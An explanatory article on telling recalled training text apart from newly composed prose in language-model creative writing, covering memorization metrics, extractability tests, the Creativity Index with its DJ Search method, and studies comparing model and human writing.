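# How to tell recalled text from new composition in creative writing by language models

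## What is the difference between recalling a text and composing one?

A large language model writes by predicting text one small piece at a time, using statistical relationships learned from its training data, a very large body of existing writing. A story it writes may contain sentences that nobody has written before, passages from the training data, word for word or nearly so, or both. Researchers call the storing of particular training passages memorization. They have mostly studied it because a model can leak private information or reproduce copyrighted work, and less often to understand how models write stories.

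*Recall* means producing a passage because training stored it, or a close variant, in the model. *Composition* means producing a passage without retrieving it as a stored sequence, even if its short phrases are common. Neither definition depends on whether the model has a mind. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) warn that "memorization" suggests a person studying for an exam, whereas its technical meaning is, loosely, that a model puts unusually high probability on specific sequences from its training data.

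Take an invented paragraph, of the kind a model might return to someone who wants a short story set by the sea:

> Ines closed the door behind her and looked at the broken jug. There was no use crying over spilt milk. It was the best of times, it was the worst of times, and her father's accordion had drifted as far as the lighthouse, where it went on playing one wet note.

The paragraph contains a stock phrase, the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, and a clause about an accordion that is presumably new. One question is whether the text overlaps with existing text, which a search can settle without examining the model. Another is whether the model stored the text, which depends on the model and its training. A third is whether the result is creative, which is a judgement on which readers may differ. The answers to these questions can differ, as they do below for the paragraph's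 phrases and for one altered version of the Dickens line.

| Words | Do they overlap with existing text? | Did the model recall them? | Are they creative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "closed the door behind her" | Yes, with countless novels | Not necessarily; ordinary English leads there | Hardly |
| "crying over spilt milk" | Yes | Probably | Not as wording |
| "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times" | Yes | Almost certainly | Dickens was; the borrowing might be |
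| "It was the best of times, it was the worst of tides" | Not as a whole line | Very likely, up to the last word | Arguably, as a joke |
| The accordion at the lighthouse | Presumably not | Presumably not | For the reader to say |

Completing a stock phrase can be a case of recall, even though idioms are common property of the language. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) uses idioms to test for recall. It selects those that have only one correct ending in any context, and whose ending can be predicted only from the whole prompt. "Crying over spilt" qualifies because general knowledge of English allows wine, water or juice, so a model must have stored the phrase to single out milk. "It's raining cats and" does not qualify, because dogs are close enough to cats in meaning that a model could guess the ending without having stored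 the phrase. GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, completed 48.2 percent of the 814 English idioms that passed the filters, so whether a stock phrase is recalled varies from idiom to idiom even within one model.

With newer models the picture is less clean. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025), which tested how well models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 understand idioms in several languages, reports higher accuracy on the idioms that the models had memorized. In Chinese, though, some models also did well on unmemorized ones, perhaps by working out the meaning from the parts and the context. (That concerns understanding an idiom, and a model that writes a story has to produce one.)

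How much a text overlaps with existing writing doesn't determine how creative it is, because writers quote on purpose and a sentence without precedent can be dull. Despite its name, the Creativity Index measures overlap, since it scores how little of a text matches existing writing.

### How a model produces text

A model does not work on words directly. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 1 has a vocabulary of 32,000. From the tokens so far, the model computes a score y, called a logit, for every entry v in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

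P(v) = exp(y_v) / Σ exp(y_u), with the sum running over all entries u.

In an example from Lemley and Cooper, the token "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

The rule for picking the next token is separate from the model. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time, apart from small differences between machines. Sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. Researchers often use top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens, often with k = 40. With sampling, the same model may continue "Harry" with "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next. A sampled story is therefore one of many that the model could produce from the same prompt, and finding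 no recalled text in one draft does not rule out a recalled paragraph in another.

Models also differ in which stages of training they have gone through. A base model has only been pre-trained to predict the next token in raw text, so it continues documents. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. But a model can have some post-training without being a chatbot, as Lemley and Cooper point out about Llama 3.1 70B. Companies also add filters around their chatbots, which can block a passage that the model has stored. These differences matter for creative writing because many memorization experiments give a non-chatbot model the opening of an existing document, while someone who wants a story usually types a request to a chatbot.

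The same prompting procedure can give very different results with different novels. In earlier work that Lemley and Cooper recount, Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet of its beginning. The two texts matched at 99.2 percent, and most of the differences were formatting and American spelling. With Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, the model wrote fluent prose in the manner of the book but did not reproduce its text. The output named James Stark and Sandman Slim, though neither name was in the prompt, so the model had evidently kept something about the novel. By the definitions above, the prose still looks like composition, but composition that draws on Kadrey's work. The model may also have stored some of his sentences that a different prompt would bring out.

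### Inside the network

A language model turns token numbers into probabilities for the next token by passing them through a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a long list of numbers, and every layer revises the list at every position. Haviv and colleagues treat these revisions as a gradual refinement. They apply the model's final read-out step to the numbers at an intermediate layer to get a provisional prediction for the next token.

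Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) do most of the revising. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the current position. For a 64-token passage, the weights form a triangular table, 64 by 64. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) observed in *Guess or Recall?* that when a passage roughly repeats itself, strong weights link the repeated stretches and appear as diagonal lines in the table. MLPs work on each position separately and transform what the heads have gathered there.

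The word "weights" also has a more common meaning, the numbers a model learns in training, which stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text, and they change with every input. So a memorized passage is stored in the weights, and the model recalls it through its activations. Researchers can therefore study recall by changing activations. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) describes a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. In a technique called patching, a researcher replaces one activation with the value recorded on a different input and checks whether the output changes.

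### Extractability and the memorization score

Researchers can't yet locate a given paragraph inside a model, so they mostly look for stored text by trying to make the model produce it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives a widely used definition. A string s is *extractable with k tokens of context* if it directly follows some k-token string p in the training data and the model produces s when prompted with p under greedy decoding. Suppose the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. A very short prompt leaves many valid continuations, and a very long one can make the task trivial. Most studies settle on 30 to 50 tokens, according to Lasy and colleagues.

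Recalled text must, by definition, have been in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) use *completion* to mean that a model correctly finishes a passage the tester already knows. They call the passage *extractable* only if someone can also prove that it was in the training data.

Extraction means deliberately prompting a model for training text, while Lemley and Cooper reserve the word *regurgitation* for training text that appears unasked. A novelist who requests a new scene and receives someone else's has encountered regurgitation. Lemley and Cooper say that how often this happens is poorly understood. Other text in the prompt can also affect whether a passage is extractable. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models with and without retrieved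 documents in the prompt. A core of passages stayed extractable either way, but adding the documents made some passages near the threshold extractable and others no longer so. Whether a request for a story has a similar effect is a separate question.

Extractability is all or nothing. The memorization score allows for degrees. Let y_1, …, y_n be the true continuation and x_1, …, x_n the model's greedy continuation. Then

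M = (1/n) Σ 1(x_i = y_i),

where 1(x_i = y_i) equals 1 if the two tokens at position i are identical and 0 if they differ. A score of 1 means a perfect copy. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, who worked with n = 32, illustrate the score with made-up continuations of ten tokens. One of them follows the prompt "The case defendant is":

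| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True continuation | Billy | Bob | . | They | are | on | trial | for | tax | fraud |
| Model's continuation | Billy | Bob | . | Are | they | really | on | trial | for | tax |
| Match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here M = 3/10 = 0.3. Most of the original wording is still there, but the extra word shifts "on trial for tax" one place to the right, so no tokens match from that point on. In another example from the paper, the true text has Jane Doe living in the United States and the model's text has John Doe living in the United Kingdom. Seven of the ten tokens match, so M = 0.7, although the sentence is now about a different person in a different country.

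One repair is to count edits. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. It comes to 4 for the Billy Bob pair, where the position-by-position comparison finds 7 mismatches. (For the Doe pair it is 3 either way; counting edits does nothing about meaning.)

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) describe a passage of fiction that a model recalls but that the standard test for exact copying misses. They prompted Llama 1 13B with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and computed the probability of whole continuations under top-40 sampling by multiplying the probabilities of their tokens. Even if each of fifty tokens had a probability of 0.9, the product would be only about 0.005. Fitzgerald's exact words had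 a probability of 0.1431, or about one run in seven. However, the greedy continuation, which takes the most probable token at each step, differed slightly from the book, so the passage is not extractable by the standard test. The greedy version, the exact one and a third near copy together had a probability of 0.3579, so more than one run in three would give the passage in a form that a reader of the novel would probably recognize.

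Text can also have a high probability because it is easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. Prompted with 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next ten in 7.54 percent of the older passages and in roughly 1.8 percent of the newer ones, which it could not have stored. They therefore propose calling a text extractable only if its probability is higher than comparable unseen text reaches and the model would produce it in a realistic number of attempts.

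### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

A model can reproduce text exactly for several reasons. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia, a family of open models, prompts of 32 tokens and sorted the sequences whose next 32 tokens it reproduced exactly into three categories. *Recitation* covers text with at least six duplicates in the training corpus, such as software licences, web-page boilerplate and liturgy. The Dickens line would surely qualify. *Reconstruction* covers sequences that follow a template with one logical continuation. They tested for only two templates, repetition ("Go Go Go") and numbers that count upwards. *Recollection* covers the remaining sequences, which the model reproduces even though they are neither much duplicated nor templated. A page from an obscure novel would belong here.

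Recitation accounted for most memorized sequences at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49 percent of memorized sequences in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.34 percent in the largest (12 billion). But recollection may not be a fully separate category. Much of the recollected prose was legal or liturgical text, which circulates in many slightly different versions. Dentan and colleagues trained classifiers on attention weights and found no distinct mechanism behind recollection.

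Reconstruction is the awkward category for fiction, because a model can reproduce a sequence exactly even if it never appeared in the training data. The natural-language examples that Prashanth and colleagues found were often chapter indexes, where this matters little, but verse and stories also follow patterns. A model that had seen only the first two verses of "Ten Green Bottles" could write the verse for six bottles by counting down. That verse would be composed, even though every word matched the printed song. In practice, a large model has almost certainly seen the whole song many times in training, so recitation would explain the verse equally well, and the text would be the same either way. Folk tales in which three brothers attempt the same task follow a looser pattern, which the study's two templates would miss. A model can also repeat a refrain by copying it from earlier in the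 same poem, without having memorized it.

Liu and colleagues tested whether language models could still complete sequences word for word after those sequences were removed from the training data. They trained models from scratch, collected the 50-token sequences that the models completed exactly, deleted them from the data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40 percent of them. Some of these were counting sequences or other predictable patterns, but others had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data. When the filter also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 percent, which suggests that leftover copies and fragments accounted for most of the remaining completions.

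## How much of a model's prose can be rebuilt from web text?

Checking a text for overlap takes only the text and a body of existing writing to compare it with. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) suspected that much of language models' apparent creativity comes from human writing on the web. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, they introduced the Creativity Index, a score based on an estimate of how much of a text someone could put together from snippets of existing web pages.

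The slides that Lu and colleagues prepared for the ICLR conference show examples of these snippets in an abstract ChatGPT wrote for an essay on poetry and AI. The abstract's opening words, "The advancement of technology has led to the", also occur on a page about electronics, and "However, the question remains: can AI" occurs on a page about whether software can replace recruiters. These phrases are too common to count as plagiarism of either page, but a good part of the abstract consists of phrases like them.

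### From matches to a score

For a text x and a minimum length L, *L-uniqueness* is the share of the words in x that lie in no matching n-gram of L or more words, where a matching n-gram is one that also occurs in the reference corpus:

uniq(x, L) = (number of words in x that lie in no matching n-gram with n ≥ L) / (number of words in x)

The minimum length L is necessary because very short runs of words match web text however original the writing is. Almost any English story contains "of the", for example. As L grows, fewer runs are long enough to count, so L-uniqueness rises or stays the same.

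The invented sentence "She closed the door behind her, humming, and went down the stairs" has twelve words. Suppose the corpus contains the first six words as one run and the last five as another, but no run of five or more words from the sentence that includes "humming".

| L | Matching runs of at least L words | Words outside them | L-uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "She closed the door behind her"; "and went down the stairs" | "humming" | 1/12 |
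| 6 | "She closed the door behind her" | the last six | 6/12 |
| 7 | none | all twelve | 1 |

The Creativity Index adds up L-uniqueness over a range of L, so a higher score means less overlap. From L = 5 to L = 7, the sentence scores 1/12 + 6/12 + 1 = 1.58.

The main text of the paper gives the sum no upper limit. Taken literally, the sum would be infinite for every text, because every L above the length of the longest match has an L-uniqueness of 1 and so adds 1. In an appendix, Lu and colleagues specify that they sum from L = 5 to L = 12, except in their experiment with GPT-4, where they stop at 7. With the eight values from 5 to 12, the index runs from 0 to 8, and the sentence about the stairs scores 6.58.

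The index compares texts using runs of between 5 and 12 words because L-uniqueness was close to 0 for most texts at L = 5 and close to 1 at L = 12, for people and models alike. So nearly all prose can be rebuilt from five-word runs found on the web, but almost none from twelve-word runs.

There is a simpler way to read the score. A word counts as unique at every L greater than the length of the longest matching run it belongs to. Let m be that length, replacing any value below 4 with 4 and any value above 12 with 12. The word then counts as unique at 12 − m values of L, and therefore

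Creativity Index = 12 − (average of m over all the words).

In the example, six words have m = 6, five have m = 5, and "humming" has m = 4. The average is 65/12, or 5.42, which gives 6.58 again.

Because the index is an average, a story with a long recalled passage can get the same score as one without. For example, two 240-word stories could both have an index of 5. In the first, the longest matching run around every word has seven words, so each word contributes 5. In the second, 200 words lie in runs of six, and the remaining 40 are a single passage copied word for word from a novel. The 200 words contribute 6 each and the 40 contribute nothing, which also averages to 5. A list of the matching runs would show the difference.

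Other measures of novelty can give very different figures for the same text. Lu and colleagues contrast their index with work by Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024), who used a tool called Rusty-DAWG to calculate what percentage of a text's n-grams of a given length occur in the corpus. In the sentence about the stairs, five of the eight 5-grams are new, or 62.5 percent, but the sentence's L-uniqueness at L = 5 is only 8.3 percent. The gap is due to the word "humming", which makes every 5-gram that contains it new but counts as only one new word out of twelve in L-uniqueness.

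### Searching a web-sized corpus

A twelve-word sentence contains 36 runs of five or more words, and a text of 256 words contains nearly 32,000. Looking up every one of them would take too long. Lu and colleagues devised an algorithm, DJ Search, that skips most of the lookups. (The name compares a text built from snippets to a DJ's remix.)

DJ Search keeps two pointers, one at the first word of the run it is testing and one at the last. If the run occurs in the corpus, the algorithm moves the end pointer one word to the right and tests the longer run. If the run does not occur, longer runs starting at the same word cannot occur either, so the algorithm moves the start pointer one word to the right. If that would leave fewer than L words, it moves the end pointer too. The end pointer never has to go back, because any run that occurs in the corpus also occurs there without its first word.

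On the sentence about the stairs, with L = 5, DJ Search finds words 1–5 and then words 1–6, but fails on words 1–7. It drops words from the front and tries 2–7 and 3–7, then tries 4–8, 5–9, 6–10 and 7–11. All six fail, and it then finds 8–12. That makes ten lookups instead of 36. Every lookup moves at least one pointer to the right, and neither pointer can make more than |x| moves, where |x| is the number of words in the text. The total therefore never exceeds 2|x|, which is 512 for a text of 256 words.

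Each lookup for an exact match uses Infini-gram, a search tool that can find any sequence of words in a very large corpus within milliseconds. If Infini-gram finds nothing, DJ Search can look for a paraphrase using a version of Word Mover's Distance, which compares phrases by the meanings of their words. Each word has an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings reaches 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

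To compare a phrase w with a phrase v, the program first discards stop words such as "the" and "on". For each remaining word of w it finds the most similar word in v and notes how far the similarity falls short of 1. It averages these shortfalls:

D(w→v) = average, over the words a in w, of [1 − (highest cosine similarity between a and any word in v)]

It then does the same in the other direction and takes the larger of D(w→v) and D(v→w) as the distance. Checking both directions keeps a short phrase from matching a longer one just because the longer one contains its words. For example, "storm" and "sea" have exact matches in "a storm at sea destroyed the village church", but "destroyed", "village" and "church" have no close match in the shorter phrase, "a storm at sea".

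This method is fast because the vocabulary is fixed, so the program can calculate the similarity of every pair of words in advance. Methods that embed whole phrases would have to process each phrase in the corpus separately. DJ Search still looks for paraphrases only in the documents most similar to the text, which it first selects using a standard keyword-ranking method called BM25.

Paraphrase matches are less reliable than exact ones. Word Mover's Distance ignores word order, so it treats "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as identical. The two-pointer shortcut is also guaranteed to work only for exact matches. A paraphrase score is an average, so a run that fails the test might pass with one more well-matched word at the end, but DJ Search never checks the longer run. The paper gives the threshold as a Word Mover's Distance of 0.95, but presumably means a similarity of 0.95,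 because a distance cutoff that high would let almost any two phrases match.

### Human writers and models of 2022 to 2024

Lu and colleagues compared people and models on novels, poems and speeches, with 100 human texts in each genre. The novel excerpts came from a dataset of book snippets, the poems from a website of popular modern poetry and the speeches from an archive of famous American oratory. The excerpts from novels and speeches were just over 256 words long. Each model received the opening sentence or line of a human text and a plain request to continue it as a novel, poem or speech. Each continuation could be up to 288 tokens long, a little over 200 words.

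The models were OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat, and two models with openly available weights, Tulu 2 and OLMo Instruct. They date from 2022 to early 2024, so the results come from models several generations older than current ones.

The reference corpus was RedPajama, a collection of English web pages. The paper gives the corpus size as 900 million documents in one place and 100 billion in another. The size matters because adding documents to a corpus can only add matches, so index scores from different corpora are not comparable.

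A famous speech is already on the web, so without a correction it would match its own copies and score 0. For human texts older than the corpus, Lu and colleagues therefore removed every page that seemed to copy, quote or cite the text. They discarded a page if at least 90 percent of the text reappeared on it in the same order. If the share was between 30 and 90 percent, they used LLaMA 2 Chat to check whether the page contained a copy or quotation. They also treated the author's name or the work's title on a page as a sign that the page cited the text. The novels in the main comparison didn't need this filter because they came out after the corpus's cutoff date.

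On exact matches, the human texts scored 52.2 percent higher than the models' in novels, 31.1 percent higher in poems and 115.3 percent higher in speeches, for an average of 66.2 percent. Differences this large would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance with 600 texts per genre. The differences among the models were much smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

The figure for speeches also limits how original the models' wording can have been. The index cannot exceed 8, so if people scored 115.3 percent higher, the models averaged at most about 3.7. By the formula above, the average word of a machine-written speech was then in a matching run of at least eight words. Speeches have plenty of stock phrases that a model can reuse, and the human speeches in the sample were famous, presumably remembered partly for their unusual wording.

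In every genre, Lu and colleagues compared established writers' work with a model's answer to a short, plain request. They wanted to measure impressive machine text against high-quality human writing, and they acknowledge that plenty of human prose is unoriginal. So the results don't show that the average person's writing overlaps less with web text than these models' writing did. Filtering doesn't explain the gap, since the human lead is still 52.2 percent for the unfiltered novels and is smallest for the filtered poems.

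Scores also vary among human writers. In a separate comparison, classic literature scored 21.6 percent higher than popular young adult fiction and 13.8 percent higher than books from 2023. *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4 percent higher than *Twilight*, although both are young adult novels. Lu and colleagues suggest that the classics score higher because of their complex themes, innovative technique and rich language. But there could be other reasons, such as age. Older novels use constructions that are rare on the modern web, so they would score well even if they were ordinary in their day.

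Unusual names raise the score too. Replacing "She" with "Ines" in the sentence about the stairs raises its index from 6.58 to 7.17 if "Ines closed the door behind her" does not occur in the corpus, though the sentence is no more original. *The Hunger Games* has many invented names, which may account for some of its lead.

Lu and colleagues also used the index to detect machine-written text, treating a higher score as a sign of a human author. They judged it by a standard measure, the probability that the detector ranks a random human text above a random machine text. The index beat DetectGPT, the strongest earlier method that needs no training examples, by 30.2 percent. It also did better than Ghostbuster, a detector trained on thousands of ChatGPT texts, in five of six kinds of writing. The tests included news articles and mathematical proofs as well as the three creative genres. In the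 news test, the human articles were real journalism but the models wrote from fake headlines, so differences in subject matter may have helped to separate them.

### What raises or lowers the score

Lu and colleagues tested whether asking a model for fresher prose produces it. They gave ChatGPT prompts for novel writing that told it, for instance, to "be bold and creative" or to think of itself as a creative writer. The index hardly changed, and the differences between prompts were not significant (p = 0.23). Neither sampling from a wider or narrower range of likely words nor changing the length of the human text in the prompt made a significant difference. Larger versions of LLaMA 2 Chat and Tulu 2 did not consistently score higher or lower than smaller ones. The prompt results come from one 2023 model, and a newer one might respond differently.

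The stage of training had a much larger effect. Lu and colleagues compared GPT, LLaMA 2 and OLMo models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training that steers a model towards outputs people prefer. After RLHF, the index for novel writing fell by an average of 30.1 percent when they counted exact matches alone, but by only 8.9 percent when they also counted paraphrases.

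The difference between these figures suggests that alignment mostly changed the wording. If the aligned models had also started to borrow much more content, the index that includes paraphrases should have fallen further. Lu and colleagues similarly suggest that the models may have picked up styles that people like during RLHF, which made their phrasing less varied. An aligned model might write "a mix of fear and excitement" where a base model would have put a similar thought in less familiar words. A fall of 30.1 percent in the index therefore doesn't mean that alignment made the models recite more passages from their training data.

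In novel writing, by contrast, counting paraphrases increased the human lead from 52.2 to 102.5 percent. The models evidently wrote many passages that resembled web text in content but not in exact wording, and the novelists wrote fewer. The effect is clearest in long runs. At L = 11, the gap in L-uniqueness between OLMo's text and human text was 3.7 percent with exact matching and 16.3 percent with paraphrases included. An exact-match search would miss most of that difference, though the looser matching may also have counted some accidental resemblances.

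### Many sources or a few

The matches in a text could come from thousands of unrelated pages or from only a few. A few sources would be more interesting for the study of recall, because a model that recites a passage should match the pages that contain it over a long stretch. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for the set of documents that together cover as much of a text as possible. Finding the best set is too slow, so they used a greedy method that repeatedly adds whichever document covers the most words not yet covered.

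With the 50 best documents for each text, and with paraphrases included, L-uniqueness at L = 5 averaged 32.8 percent for machine texts and 56.6 percent for human ones. On average, the 50 documents covered about two-thirds of the words in a machine text but less than half of those in a human text. Bringing L-uniqueness below 50 percent took an average of 13.4 documents for machine texts and 41.2 for human texts.

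So the models' prose resembled particular documents more closely than the novelists' prose did. But if it takes 13 documents to cover half of a text of just over 200 words, each document covers only about eight words. Such a story matches short phrases from many documents, whereas a copied page would mostly match one. Because these figures are averages, a few stories could still follow a single source closely. Lu and colleagues also caution that overlap does not prove that a model memorized a specific document, since the same fragment may occur in many places, including text outside the reference corpus.

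### GPT-4 and later models

The index works best when the reference corpus covers roughly the same writing as the model's training data. RedPajama did not match GPT-4's training data this well, because GPT-4's knowledge extended two years past RedPajama's cutoff date and its training data included private material. If GPT-4 repeated a phrase from a newer or private source, the search would find no match and count the phrase as unique.

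Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the web pages with text written by other models. They took 150,000 sentences from RedPajama and had three small open-weight models, from the Gemma, Llama 3 and Mistral families, continue them into longer documents. These models had knowledge cutoffs similar to GPT-4's. Far fewer long runs matched in this substitute corpus, and L-uniqueness was close to 1 at L = 7, so Lu and colleagues summed it only from L = 5 to L = 7. The maximum score was 3, and human novelists scored 30.3 percent higher than GPT-4.

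The substitution assumes that models with similar training data memorize similar patterns, so a phrase that GPT-4 shares with Gemma or Llama 3 probably comes from training text they have in common. That is plausible, but models can also sound alike because companies give them similar post-training, while human novelists have no particular reason to sound like any of them. The comparison therefore measures how much GPT-4 writes like other models, not how much of its prose someone could rebuild from human writing, and the 30.3 percent isn't comparable to the 52.2 percent from the web search.

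In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have since included the index in a set of creativity tests for 17 newer models, released between December 2023 and April 2025, among them GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They used exact matches only and divided the sum from L = 5 to L = 12 by 8, so that scores run from 0 to 1. They then combined the index with results on other tasks, such as finding unusual uses for a bottle and new solutions to mathematics problems, into a broader novelty score. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest novelty score, 0.616, but that score is weak evidence about overlap with existing text because it also depends on the other tasks.

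Hou and colleagues warn that models with later release dates may have an advantage on the index. As with GPT-4, a newer model can repeat phrases from text that is too recent to be in the corpus. If the index rose from one generation of models to the next, the models might be writing more original sentences, or the corpus might just be getting old. A newer crawl would update the corpus but also add pages written by chatbots, and a match with one of those wouldn't show that a model had borrowed from a person.

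The same difficulty applies to the newest models studied this way. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) calculated the index for 100 short stories by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, and for 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit. They kept RedPajama as the reference corpus and the range from 5 to 12. They mainly wanted to know whether the index agrees with readers, and it barely did. Its correlation with readers' ratings of creativity was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it did not exceed 0.11 for any of the ten other qualities they rated, such as originality and surprise. Each story had only about two ratings on average, and ratings that noisy would weaken any correlation. However, on the same ratings, a measure of repetitive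 sentence structure reached a correlation of 0.29 with one of the qualities. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) also found the index a poor guide to experts' preferences, which reasoning models came closer to matching.

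## When does a match show that the passage was recalled?

If twelve consecutive words of a model's story also appear in a published novel, the model did not necessarily recall them from that novel. The novel may not have been in the training data, or the model may have trained on it without storing those words. The words could have come from another text or from the user's prompt. They may also be so predictable that the model would have written them anyway. Lu and colleagues caution that a match in the Creativity Index does not prove that the model memorized a particular document, and the same caution applies to any search for matching text.

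### Matches that arise by chance

Short runs of words often match a large corpus by coincidence. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured this in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, using prompts that they wanted to be new to the models. They collected everyday sentences that volunteers had written for the Tatoeba collection, added others from sources outside the training data, and removed every sentence that appeared in full in the training data. The remaining sentences still shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with the training data on average, and the longest shared run was 49 tokens.

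Of 2,000 English sentences from Tatoeba, 826 occurred in full in Dolma 3, the corpus of about six trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3. Some matches may be copies of Tatoeba itself. Others are presumably so ordinary that several people wrote them independently. The Creativity Index counts matches of five or more words, so many of the matches that lower a story's score are short enough to be coincidences.

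### Where the words came from

A match can point to recall only if the text was in the training data. Companies often don't release that data, so researchers have to search a substitute. For Llama 2, *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a public corpus called SlimPajama. It treats the matches as text from SlimPajama and doesn't claim that Llama 2 trained on it.

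The date of the matching text matters too. Suzanne Collins's 2025 novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". If a model whose training data ended in 2023 put a stanza of the poem into a story, a search could return Collins's novel, which the model cannot have seen.

Even with the complete training data, a search may find the same words in many documents. Barmina and colleagues took matches of at least 50 tokens from the output of three models and counted how often the first 50 tokens of each match occurred in the training data. In Dolma 3 the median was between 18 and 71 occurrences, depending on the kind of prompt. When they prompted a model with the opening of a training document, most of the long matches came from other documents.

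A model is more likely to store a passage that appears many times in its training data, so a long match with a common text is good evidence of recall. But the more copies there are, the less the match shows about which one was the source. For example, a model that ends its story with "This is a work of fiction. Names, characters, places and incidents" has very likely recalled the notice, but because the notice appears in thousands of novels, the match doesn't identify any one of them as the source.

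Matching text can also come from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B passages to repeat word for word. It repeated 70.1 percent of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6 percent of 3,000 that were too recent to be in it. The model was copying from the prompt, so its success with the training passages is no evidence that it had memorized them. A novelist who pastes in a chapter and asks for the next one could get sentences from the pasted chapter back in the same way.

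### Why length matters

Because the probability of a continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, it falls quickly with length. If every token has the same probability, the results are:

| Probability of each token | Whole continuation, 10 tokens | Whole continuation, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0000000000000009 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Raising the probability of each token from 0.9 to 0.99 makes an exact match of ten tokens less than three times as likely, but an exact match of fifty tokens more than a hundred times as likely. To have a good chance of reproducing fifty tokens exactly, a model must assign a probability close to 1 to nearly every one, including those where the author could easily have chosen a different word. Llama 1 13B reproduced the passage from *The Great Gatsby* about one time in seven, which works out to an average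 probability of 0.96 per token.

Many researchers therefore use 50 tokens as the minimum length, though nothing changes abruptly at that point. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) uses this threshold and reports that the choice of threshold strongly affects how much text counts as memorized. Barmina and colleagues also use 50 tokens and acknowledge that they did not check this minimum against comparable unseen text.

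Even a long passage can be predictable. A Wikipedia article about this year's football season may follow the wording of last year's, so a model could give a high probability to a long stretch of it without having seen it. Nicholas Carlini, a memorization researcher quoted in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), argues that storage is the only possible explanation when a model reproduces training text that is "sufficiently large and unique". An article that follows last year's wording isn't unique enough to meet that standard, even if it is long enough.

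### Comparing seen text with unseen text

Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia test of OLMo 2 32B shows how much of a model's success at matching a passage is due to prediction rather than recall. They used 5,000 passages from the training data, dated from 2021 to the end of 2023, and 5,000 controls from 2024, which the model could not have memorized. They checked the model's greedy continuations at every length from 1 to 50 tokens.

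| Length of the continuation | Reproduced, seen in training | Reproduced, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% |
| 3 tokens | about 32% | about 22% |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | about 1.8% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.02% |

At ten tokens, the model reproduced unseen text about 24 percent as often as seen text. A study that tested only seen passages would have attributed their entire 7.54 percent match rate to memorization, though prediction alone could account for about a quarter of it. The comparison does not identify which matches make up that quarter.

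Exact fifty-token matches occurred for 37 of the seen passages and one of the unseen ones. That one contained text from before the cutoff, so it was not really unseen. A match of this length was therefore strong evidence of memorization in this test, although the model produced very few.

Since greedy decoding misses some likely passages, as it did with *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues also scored each passage by its probability under top-40 sampling and compared the scores of the seen passages with those of the controls. For a passage s and N controls, they calculate

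p̂(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

and claim that the model memorized s only if p̂(s) is no greater than a false-positive rate chosen in advance. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1 percent, at most four controls may score as high as the passage.

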